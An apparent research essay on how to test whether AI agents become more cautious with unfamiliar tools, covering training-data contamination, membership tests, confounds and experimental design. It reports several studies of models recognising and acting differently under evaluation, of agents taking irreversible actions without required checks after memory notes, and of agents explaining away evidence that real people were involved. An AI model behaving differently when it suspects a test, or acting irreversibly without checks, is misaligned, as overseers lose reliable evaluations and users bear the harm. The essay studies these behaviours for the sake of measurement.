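All six measures would rate the altered version of `delete_record` the same as the original, because its name and description are unchanged. An estimate that accounts for changed behaviour has to use what the tools return. A researcher with access to token probabilities could compute how unlikely each tool reply is under the model, given the call and everything before it. But if both versions answer a deletion with "done", they will score the same until the agent tries to restore the record.

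## What can be claimed about novelty when the training data is secret?

Counting n-grams and comparing embeddings both require the training text, which the developers of most widely used agents keep secret. Outsiders can still support some claims about what is new to such an agent, but only claims much narrower than "this agent has never seen anything like it".

### What outsiders do not know

An agent may have learned about the customer database from at least six kinds of material.

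| Material | What it could have taught the agent |
|---|---|
| Web pages and public code | What a tool called `delete_record` usually does |
| Licensed text | How a commercial database works, from manuals that aren't on the web |
| Recorded tool use | Which calls to make, in what order, and whether to check first |
| Synthetic environments | How hundreds of invented databases behave |
| Logs and failure reports from users | How private tools behave, and which mistakes to avoid |
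| Practice in one harness | The format of calls and replies |

Outsiders can search much of the public web themselves. They usually can't search the rest, which includes most of an agent's practice with tools.

Some developers publish the number of tools they used. For its model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, partly to teach the model to use unfamiliar tools. Other models then played users and agents to produce recorded runs with these tools. But *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot did not disclose its training datasets or the sources of the 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the more than 23,000 tools resembled `delete_record`.

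DeepSeek, another Chinese company, gives more detail in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). These are the agent tasks from the model's reinforcement learning.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Internet |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic | Generated |

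According to DeepSeek, none of these requests came from real users. An agent built the 1,827 synthetic environments used for the general tasks. It gathered data from the internet into a database, wrote tools for that database, and then wrote tasks and programs to check the answers. It gradually made the tasks harder, adding tools as needed. In DeepSeek's trip-planning example, the tools include `get_all_hotels_by_city` and `get_city_by_hotel`. An experimenter who now invents a hotel database with similar lookups may get new names and data, but the model has already been trained on nearly the same thing.

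DeepSeek also reports that the environments and toolsets in its tool-use benchmarks did not occur in the model's reinforcement learning. The model could still have seen them in pretraining or in the earlier part of post-training, when DeepSeek used material produced by specialist models. It could also have practiced with very similar tools during reinforcement learning.

Totals like these leave out the harness, which can matter as much as the tools. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* warns that fine-tuning data is tied to specific versions of tools and generalizes poorly as they change. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest model still had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats late in post-training. The team added a last round of fine-tuning to fix this, so the model was more familiar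 with those formats at release than it had been one stage earlier.

Even an independent evaluator's harness may be familiar to the model being tested. The research group Epoch AI gives the models it tests both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool. Epoch AI writes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it does this partly because other developers often adopt these formats too.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

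SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the public history of 12 Python projects. An agent gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, writes its own fix, and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI released this selection in August 2024, and developers soon used it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

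OpenAI looked for exposure by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. It gave GPT-5 the problem, the original fix and the hidden tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. A third model graded how much problem-specific information the questioned model revealed. In the strongest cases, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

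All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identifier to produce details of the bug report and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

This is strong evidence of exposure to those particular problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems are affected, and a count based on recitation would only be a minimum, because a model can have trained on a problem without being able to recite it.

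GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing SWE-bench. The score is inflated either way, because the model knew something that the test was meant to withhold. Deleting every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would still leave Django's documentation, so the problem would remain familiar.

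The benchmark had faulty tests as well. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only a fix that used a particular function name that was not in the problem statement.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. Frontier models' success rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The rise in scores doesn't show how familiar the problems had become, since models may have improved, trained on similar material, or both.

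### Random names, cutoff dates and private tests

Maekawa and colleagues call FuncBenchGen "contamination-free" because it creates functions with random names at the time of the test. This can rule out verbatim copies in the training data if the names are random enough. The name `tool_2c9f` ends in four characters with 16 possible values each, which allows only 65,536 names, so this one may well appear in the training data. With 32 such characters, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible names, and a chance match is practically impossible. The experimenter also has to choose a new seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, because anyone who runs the same program with a published seed gets the same tools.

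Neither precaution makes a tool's structure new, and developers can train agents on invented tools such as those Castellani and colleagues released.

A pretraining cutoff doesn't establish that later material is new to a model, because the model may have seen it in a later stage of training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example using problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the pretraining cutoff of the models studied. The researchers mixed half of these problems into the data for reinforcement learning. A check based on the pretraining cutoff would have counted every problem as new, including those the models had just been trained on.

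Developers can collect new tools automatically, too. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes a program that visits online marketplaces for Model Context Protocol tools and turns what it finds into training examples. After a large initial crawl, it only has to process newly released tools. A tool could therefore enter someone's training data soon after its release.

Running a private test on a commercial agent over the internet exposes the test to the agent's developer, because the tool schemas, the requests and the agent's calls pass through the developer's servers. The terms of service determine whether the developer may keep this material or train on it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek collects failures that its employees report, reconstructs the tools and conditions under which they occurred, and has the model practise on them. A developer could turn a single failed test run into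 a training environment in the same way. The paper is not evidence that DeepSeek trains on customers' tests, since the reports come from employees.

A private test is most convincing the first time a researcher uses it with a given developer's models, so researchers should record which models received it and when. OpenAI also advises protecting published test files with a password and adding canary strings. These are unique markers that let developers find the files and filter them out of training data, but they work only if developers search for them.

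Researchers can also plant a detail that no agent could guess. Suppose `delete_record` accepts a random 20-character maintenance code that appears nowhere in the tool's description. If an agent supplies this code in its first call, it must have had access to the test material. If it doesn't, the researcher has learned very little about whether it had access.

The agent must also be unable to look up the answer during the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and removes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. In a study of novelty, an agent with web access could read the documentation even for a tool that came out yesterday.

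### What success and failure reveal

An agent's failure on a task does not establish that the task is novel, because agents fail at familiar tasks for many reasons. For example, the test may reject a correct answer, as some tests in SWE-bench Pro do, or the task may be long.

Success is also weak evidence of familiarity, since an agent can use a new tool by reading its description. A result is evidence about prior exposure mainly when success requires something the agent could not have found or worked out during the test. The `edit_only` parameter nearly meets this condition, and a random code would meet it fully.

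### Tests that guess whether a text was in training

A membership test is meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest kind flags a text if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. This produces false alarms because ordinary phrases are probable even if the exact text was not in the training data. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* that existing tests often flag text the model was not trained on.

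For a stronger test of whether a text was in the training data, researchers train some reference models with the text and some without it, then check which group the model in question resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that one such test, LiRA, easily beats chance on pretrained language models, whereas weaker tests often do no better than guessing. But outsiders can't easily run a strong test on a commercial agent, because they would need to train many comparable models, which is very expensive, and they don't know what data to use.

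To measure how reliable a membership test is, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the training data, and the two groups must not differ in any other way. If all the seen texts are older, for instance, a test may succeed by detecting their age. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by using the Pythia models, whose training data and training order are public. It compares text that a model was trained on before step 97,000 with text scheduled for later in training.

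The researchers first confirmed that the two groups of texts were alike. They trained classifiers on thousands of examples to tell the groups apart from the text alone, and the classifiers failed. Existing membership tests then had only limited success. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one test detected about 2.5 times as many seen texts as guessing would, but it still missed more than 95% of them. That result was for a model of only 70 million parameters, and the advantage over guessing shrank for larger models.

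An outsider can't cleanly separate tools the model saw in training from those it didn't by comparing tool schemas from before and after a cutoff date. Conventions for naming and describing tools change from year to year, and the model may respond differently to newer schemas for that reason alone.

Exposure in post-training can be especially hard to detect. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) exposed Qwen2-7B to 64 known mathematics problems, either through supervised fine-tuning or by mixing them into a set of 640 problems for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning left a far stronger trace, while tests based on probabilities detected little after reinforcement learning. This is probably because fine-tuning raises the probability of one fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any successful answer the model writes.

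Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier exposure. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) started from a model that had seen benchmark problems during supervised fine-tuning. A classifier that read the model's internal representations could detect this exposure before reinforcement learning but not after. Agents often get much of their practice with tools from reinforcement learning, so a failure to detect exposure is weakest as evidence about the training stage that matters most for agents.

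*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes tests that examine a whole dataset instead of a single text. One of them, CoDeC, adds other examples from the dataset to the prompt and measures how this changes the model's confidence. CoDeC works without access to the training data, but it needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether the schema's text was in the training data, and a tool like `get_invoice_status` can be familiar to a model that was never trained on its schema.

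### How much a negative result is worth

A weak membership test may tell a researcher little about whether a tool schema was in an agent's training data. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it was, and the test flags 60% of seen schemas and 50% of unseen ones. Out of 200 such schemas, 100 would be seen and 100 unseen, so the test would flag 60 seen schemas and 50 unseen ones. A flag would therefore raise the researcher's estimate only from 50% to about 55%.

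| | Seen | Unseen | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 50 | 60/110 ≈ 55% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 50 | 40/90 ≈ 44% |

If the test doesn't flag the schema, the probability of exposure falls only from 50% to 44%. A researcher who reported that "a membership test found no evidence of contamination" would be correct, but readers would probably take this as much stronger evidence than it is.

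Pooling many schemas can help. Suppose 100 schemas come from the same source, so the agent has seen either all of them or none, and the test flags exactly 50. This result is 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 times as likely if the agent has seen the schemas as if it hasn't, so the probability of exposure falls from 50% to about 11%.

This calculation makes two assumptions that are hard to justify for tools. The first is that the test's errors are independent, but schemas from one source share so much wording that the test may misjudge them all in the same way. The second is that the false-alarm rate is 50% for schemas like these. To measure that rate, the researcher needs comparable schemas that the agent certainly hasn't seen.

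### Models with published data

The most direct remedy is to study a model whose training data is public. Until recently, most such models were small and made poor agents. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion parameters and scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a tool-use benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its developers released 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data and 380 intermediate versions of the six K2-Horizon models.

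The release is less complete for the stages that trained the models to use tools. Recorded agent runs are first used in the stage after pretraining. For that stage and for post-training, the developers published the programs that generated the data, which others can run again. Where those programs rely on language models, a second run will probably produce similar data but not the same text. Researchers can therefore find out what kinds of tools and tasks were used in training, but they can't search every schema and transcript.

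Searching the pretraining data also takes some care because about 10 trillion of its tokens are synthetic. The largest of its five datasets contains generated material on reasoning, planning and games, so a researcher who searches only the web pages could miss the closest match to an invented tool.

A finding about K2-Horizon doesn't necessarily apply to Claude or GPT models, which were trained on other data. But if K2-Horizon became no more cautious with tools shown to be rare in its training data, that would be strong evidence against the claim that agents in general become more cautious with such tools.

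### Creating known exposure

Researchers can also create a difference in familiarity by adding chosen problems to a model's training, as some studies of membership tests do. *LaRA* (2026) used models that others had trained by reinforcement learning on public data. It selected 30 known training problems for each model, then continued the training with these and 970 other problems, which made it possible to track how the signs of exposure changed. The unseen problems came from the 2026 AIME competition, so the seen and unseen problems may differ in age and style as well as in exposure.

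For tools, researchers can use the same two-copy comparison as with held-out tools, training one copy of an open model on `delete_record` and another on `sink_record`. They don't need to know what data the original model was trained on, because it is the same for both copies.

The added training must not itself teach the model how careful to be. If the fine-tuning runs show an agent deleting records without checking, a copy trained on them will probably do the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that familiarity made it careless. One solution is to train only on documentation and example replies. Another is to train both copies on runs that show equally careful behaviour and differ only in the tool.

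This method shows that one copy is more familiar with a tool than the other, but not how familiar either is. Extra practice adds little if the original model already knew the tool well. Varying the amount of practice, for example between 0, 10 and 1,000 runs, would show whether behaviour changes steadily with exposure.

### Audits and disclosure rules

Developers can search training data that they won't publish. A useful audit has to cover every training stage, including synthetic environments and recorded runs, and has to check for tools that work alike as well as for matching strings. Spiesberger and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 show that a search for shared 13-grams can miss nearly every reworded copy, so a finding of "no overlap" is of little use without an explanation of the search method.

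Giving a developer a test to audit also exposes the test, so the researcher should run the experiment first and send the schemas afterwards. A developer with a commercial interest in the result isn't a neutral judge, so it would help if the developer returned the closest matches and let the researcher decide how close they are.

Disclosure rules produce much coarser information. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers broad categories, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, providers list the main internet domains but not individual pages.

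Such a summary can show that a developer trained on user data, which is useful to know before running a private test, but not whether the data included a tool like `delete_record`. For research on agents, a list of the tool schemas and harnesses used in post-training, with the last date of each training stage, would be much more informative than the summary and still shorter than a full dataset.

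### Which claims the evidence can support

The claims in this table become broadly harder to support from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| "This string was generated after training." | A long random string, a dated log, and a fixed model version that is older than the string | Everything except the string |
| "This tool was published after training." | The last date of every training stage, and a search for beta versions and earlier names | Similar tools and predecessors |
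| "This agent has had more practice with tool A than with tool B." | Two copies of one model with different, known fine-tuning | Both tools, to an unknown degree |
| "This schema was not in the training data." | The complete data or a developer's audit, with a search for exact and reworded copies | The operation and the type of task |
| "No tool in the training data works like this one." | The same access, plus a comparison of what the tools do and a manual check of the closest matches | Descriptions of the idea in ordinary text |
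| "Nothing like this was in training." | A record of everything the model trained on, and a justified measure of what counts as "like this" | Nothing, if the measure is right |

Outsiders can usually establish the first claim for a commercial agent with secret training data. They can establish the second only if the developer gives reliable dates for all stages. Even most developers can't establish the last claim, because they can't determine from the data alone which similarities affect the agent.

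An experiment on caution only has to show that one condition is less familiar to the agent than another, so it doesn't need the last claim. The third claim is enough for models that researchers can fine-tune. For a commercial agent, a researcher who uses `sink_record` can say that the name and the rule were made up after the model's release and that a search of public code found no tool that works the same way. Calling it "a tool the agent has never encountered" would claim more than the researcher can know.

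## How can the effect of novelty be separated from difficulty, missing information and signs of a test?

Suppose a researcher renames `delete_record` to `tool_2c9f`, has good evidence that the new name is less familiar to an agent, and finds that the agent inspects records more often before it calls the renamed tool. Unfamiliarity may have caused the extra care, but a random name can also take up more tokens, carry less information, lead to more failed calls and make the whole database look like a test. Any of these could make an agent more careful even with a familiar tool.

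### What a random name adds and removes

Language models read common words as one or two tokens but split random strings into many. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting malicious software packages, reports that "Hello World" takes two tokens while the shorter string `_0x50e6` takes six. An agent with forty randomly named tools therefore has more tokens to read, and more to copy correctly in each call.

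Unfamiliar names can split into more tokens than familiar ones, so the effect of novelty has to be separated from that of length. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested models on programs in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual keywords. Because some of the symbols could split into many tokens, the test was repeated with symbols that GPT-4o mini's tokenizer encoded as one token each. Accuracy stayed low, which means the extra length was not the main cause. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compared common and rare words and found similar results when it used only words of exactly two tokens. For tools, if the agent's tokenizer splits `delete_record` into three tokens, the random names should have three tokens too. Researchers have to match the names separately for each model because tokenizers differ.

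New names also cause mistakes. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) renamed 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept their parameters and descriptions. The accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 100% to 80%. An agent that gets more calls wrong also reads more error messages, which are a reason to slow down. Counting only the checks before the first error avoids this problem but discards the rest of the run. Alternatively, the researcher can pair each random-name run with a familiar-name run and copy the errors across, so that if the first gets an error on its third call, the second gets the same message on its third call.

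Renaming can also remove information that a task requires, which is harder to notice. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with placeholders such as `func0`, or with names from an unrelated program. Models generally did worse, and their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. Names mattered less in a control task, where models inferred the type of a variable and the nearby code settled the answer. So part of the harm from renaming comes from lost information, and a renamed tool's description has to supply everything that its old name did. One way to check this is to show people only the renamed schema and ask them what the tool does, what it needs and whether its effects are permanent. They should answer as well as people who see the original.

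### Missing information changes caution by itself

An agent can become more or less careful even when no names change. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. The cancellation was irreversible, so an agent should have looked further or asked which one the user meant. They kept the request and the tools the same and changed only what the search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead across 16 kinds of task.

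| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Earlier agents acted far less often when they saw both records than when they saw one record and a count, although both results showed that a second record existed. The newest models opened the second record whenever the search counted it, and then never acted. If a researcher strips a tool's labels and the agent becomes more careful, the cause may likewise be missing information rather than novelty, and the size of the effect could differ a lot between older and current models.

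The second row follows from a bound that Zhao and colleagues prove. If nothing an agent can read differs between two situations, no agent can act less often in one than in the other before it asks a question. The same holds for the altered version of `delete_record`, which looks just like the original until the agent's first deletion. Researchers can therefore check the experiment by comparing how much agents inspect before their first deletion in each version. If the amounts clearly differ, something else must have changed, such as the harness.

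A system prompt line limiting the agent to what the user's words authorize cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on a counted record from 54% to 9%. It also made them act less often when only one record matched, so part of its effect was to make them more reluctant in general.

### When an agent suspects a test

Real companies have tools with meaningless names, but so do many benchmarks, and a model may know that. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work to colleagues in a simulated company's chat system and often remarked that they might be in a test. A name like `tool_2c9f` could raise the same suspicion, and an agent might then inspect every record because it thinks somebody is grading its care.

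Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction arose from a real need. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

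Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the change can go either way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that strengthened or weakened test awareness inside models, with effects that differed in size and direction between models. It also cites a finding that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Suspecting a test can also make an agent careless. Taraz and colleagues describe a UK government report on agents that were acting on the real internet but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and so explained away evidence that real people were involved.

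An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could therefore distort an experiment on novelty in two ways. It could make the agent more careful, and the researcher could wrongly credit that care to unfamiliarity. It could also hide a real effect, if unfamiliar names made the agent inspect more while the belief that nothing was real made it inspect less. The problem is serious enough that one outside evaluator, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

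Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models' suspicion of being tested came from the task or the environment. Unrealistic tools and fake-looking replies can reveal a test, but so can a request that nobody would make in ordinary use. They took tasks from their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code and ran them through their test software. Most models did no better than chance at telling these runs from the real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the same software ran scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models found them more test-like than real use. In those scenarios, the task revealed the test more than the software did.

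The same method works for the customer database. The researcher can run harmless everyday requests, such as listing today's new customers, with both sets of names, and ask a separate copy of the model which runs look like tests. If the random names raise suspicion even here, the names are the cause. The researcher can also vary the artificial look on its own, for instance by keeping `delete_record` but filling the database with customers called "Test User 1" and "Test User 2". If this increases inspection as much as random names do, suspicion is a good explanation for both increases.

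Each run should start in a fresh session. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters grew more suspicious as they answered a series of questions in one conversation. The paper compares this to demand characteristics, the cues that lead people in psychology experiments to guess what the experimenter wants to see.

Removing the runs in which an agent mentions a test can bias the comparison. If agents that suspect a test are also more careful for other reasons, and random names make suspicion more common, this removes more of the careful runs from the condition with random names than from the other. The main result should include every run, with those in which the agent mentions a test also reported separately.

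### Five controls

No single comparison deals with all of these problems. The controls below each remove one or two.

| Control | In the customer database | What it deals with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged twin task | The same request and records, with `delete_record` | Differences between tasks | Everything else that changes with the name |
| Model without the relevant training | A copy that never practised with `delete_record` | Reactions to odd strings that don't depend on practice | Any lesson in carefulness that came with the practice |
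| Equal-length names | Random names with as many tokens as `delete_record` | Length | Names that are hard to tell apart |
| Disclosed change | A line saying that the company generates its tool names automatically | Surprise, and some suspicion of a test | Care that the line itself prompts |
| Familiar environment made equally hard | `delete_record` in a longer task | Difficulty | Tasks can be hard in different ways |

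PIPE compared the success rates of trained and untrained models, and the same comparison works for caution. Suppose one copy of a model has practised with `delete_record` and another has not. The practised copy inspects the record in 30% of runs when the tool has that name and 50% when it has a random one. The unpractised copy goes from 40% to 50%. The random name adds 20 points for the first copy and 10 for the second, so only the 10-point difference between them depends on the practice. The 10 points that both copies share might come from the look of the name, or from what both learned about `delete_record` in pretraining.

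AGNI suggests telling agents what is different. When the change is disclosed this way, the twin with the familiar name should also get a line of similar length, such as a statement that tool names follow the company's usual standard. Otherwise the two versions differ in how much attention they draw to names.

Researchers can match difficulty through trial runs on tasks kept separate from the final test. If the agent completes 90% of tasks with `delete_record` and 75% with the random name, they make the familiar version harder until its success rate is also about 75%. Adding steps elsewhere in the request is better than adding near-duplicate customers, which would also give any sensible agent a reason to inspect. If inspection then rises as much in the harder familiar version as in the renamed one, difficulty is enough to explain the result.

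### What to count as care

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent can do at each point into four categories that are well suited to a study of caution.

| Category | With the customer database |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Which of these two accounts should I delete?" |
| Search, read-only | Open the record and its unpaid invoices |
| Act reversibly | Move the record to an archive |
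| Commit irreversibly | Erase the record |

Declining to act needs its own category. The order of an agent's actions matters as well as their totals, because an agent that erases a record before opening it has not been careful.

An agent can check too much. Liu and colleagues score an action by its chance of success, minus penalties for the interaction it requires and for the risk of an unauthorized irreversible change. An agent that asks three questions before every deletion would lose points for the extra interaction. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a software layer to decide how much scrutiny an action needs, adds that uncertainty alone is a poor guide. A read-only search and an irreversible transfer may each have a 20% chance of error, but the search is easy to repeat.

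Reversibility is worth varying along with novelty because it changes how much is lost when an unfamiliar name leads to a mistake. If p is the chance of deleting the wrong record and L is the resulting loss, the expected loss is p × L. Suppose a random name raises p from 2% to 10%, and L is 1 unit, for the repair, if the deletion can be undone and 50 units if it can't. The expected loss then rises by 0.08 units in the reversible case and by 4 in the irreversible one. An agent whose checks respond to risk should therefore react more strongly to an unfamiliar name when it can't undo the deletion.

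A study also needs tasks in which holding back would be wrong. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, paired ordinary tasks with impossible versions, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. They then searched for harness settings that made GPT-5.5 stop at the right moments. When the search rewarded only stopping, the agent's success on possible retail tasks not used in the search fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. In the customer database, a record under a legal hold could be paired with a matching record that has no hold. A careful agent would inspect both and delete only the second.

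### Care and unfamiliarity can come apart

Several experiments show that agents sometimes fail to notice when something is missing or strange, and sometimes notice but don't hold back or investigate. This suggests that their caution doesn't closely follow unfamiliarity.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this with tasks in which an agent had to establish certain facts before taking one action, such as checking that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable but left the request and tool interface unchanged. Without the record, three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, acted 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less often, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, the agent called the affected tool at some point, though not necessarily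 before acting.

In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues presented the tool replies to the agents as a package, then added irrelevant records to it. With the decisive record still missing, the agents made 1.0 to 1.2 more information calls per run but did not clearly change how often they acted, so counting only lookups could mislead an experimenter into reporting more care. Separately, when the requester said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases instead of 20 to 23. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that a conflict between what the requester says and what the tools show affects agents more than a missing record alone does.

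Agents can also ignore strange things in plain view. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks, either as a file called `solution.sh` or as a documented command. They measured how often agents came across the solution and how often they then opened, ran or called it.

| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Used or opened it |
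|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their environment. But some agents may have avoided a ready-made solution out of caution, because it looked like cheating or a trap. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. One model, gpt-oss-120b, used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. This gives some support to the researchers' view, because an agent that ignored the solution on principle would have no obvious reason to change its mind after more thought.

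Engländer and colleagues' most relevant result for novelty comes from giving agents a standard file editor in addition to the command shell. The agents solved more tasks but were less likely to investigate a solution they had found. The researchers suggest that a dedicated editor triggers well-practised routines. This fits the idea that familiar tools make agents explore less, though the editor also gave them another way to do the tasks.

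An agent can notice a problem without acting on it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, before any search for better settings, GPT-5.5 identified what made a task impossible in 84.4% of cases but responded fully correctly in only 40.6%. A fully correct response also required giving the right reason for stopping and not inventing a result. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. An agent may therefore register that a tool is unfamiliar but still use it as if it were familiar.

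An agent's history can affect its behavior more than its surroundings do. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, then faced simulated high-stakes tasks. Without the notes, they took an irreversible action without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. The agents were about as careless in everyday tasks such as payments as in coding tasks, even though they had received the permission and written the notes while coding.

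Every run of the experiment on caution therefore needs an empty memory. Researchers also can't create familiarity by letting the agent use `delete_record` for a few sessions first, because the agent might gain both practice and a note saying that this user doesn't like questions. In the OpenAgent experiments, a modest amount of altered training data pushed refusals to nearly 100%, so a developer's training choices can set an agent's general level of care without making any tool more or less familiar.

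### A hypothetical experiment with four conditions

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to remove a customer from the database, and the researcher records whether it opens the record before the agent first deletes anything. The tool is called either `delete_record` or a random name of the same length. Its description ends with either "A deleted record can be restored for 30 days" or "A deleted record can never be restored", and the code matches the description. Each of the four conditions has 200 runs.

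| | Familiar name | Random name | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible deletion | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Irreversible deletion | 35% | 70% | 35 points |

Inspection rises with the random name in both rows, but it rises more when the deletion is permanent. The difference between the two rises is called the interaction:

(70 − 35) − (45 − 30) = 35 − 15 = 20 points.

To see how much of this could be chance, the researcher needs its standard error. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share p of n independent runs, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The interaction combines four separate shares, so their squared errors add up:

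SE = √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] = √(0.895 / 200) ≈ 0.067.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 1.96 × 6.7 ≈ 13 points. The interaction is therefore 20 ± 13 points, or roughly 7 to 33. The two separate rises are more precise, at 15 ± 9 and 35 ± 9, because each combines only two shares.

The result also holds when measured in odds instead of percentage points. The random name multiplies the odds of inspection by about 1.9 when the deletion is reversible and by about 4.3 when it isn't. Checking a second scale is worthwhile because a difference in percentage points can shrink or disappear on another scale, especially when some rates are close to 0% or 100%. Trial runs help to avoid such extremes. If a model inspects every record under every name, as the newest models did with counted records, the inspection rate can't rise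 any further.

Detecting an interaction also takes many runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. For a large sample, this effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 19 points here. To have the same chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points, this experiment would need about 700 runs per condition.

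The 20 points suggest that the agent takes the consequences into account. If random names merely confused the agent and made it open records aimlessly, the rise should be similar in both rows. But a permanent deletion with a strangely named tool is also the condition that looks most like a safety test, so suspicion could produce the same interaction. The researcher would need to show that the rise remains when the agent has an ordinary explanation for the names, and that familiar names in an artificial-looking database don't produce the same rise.

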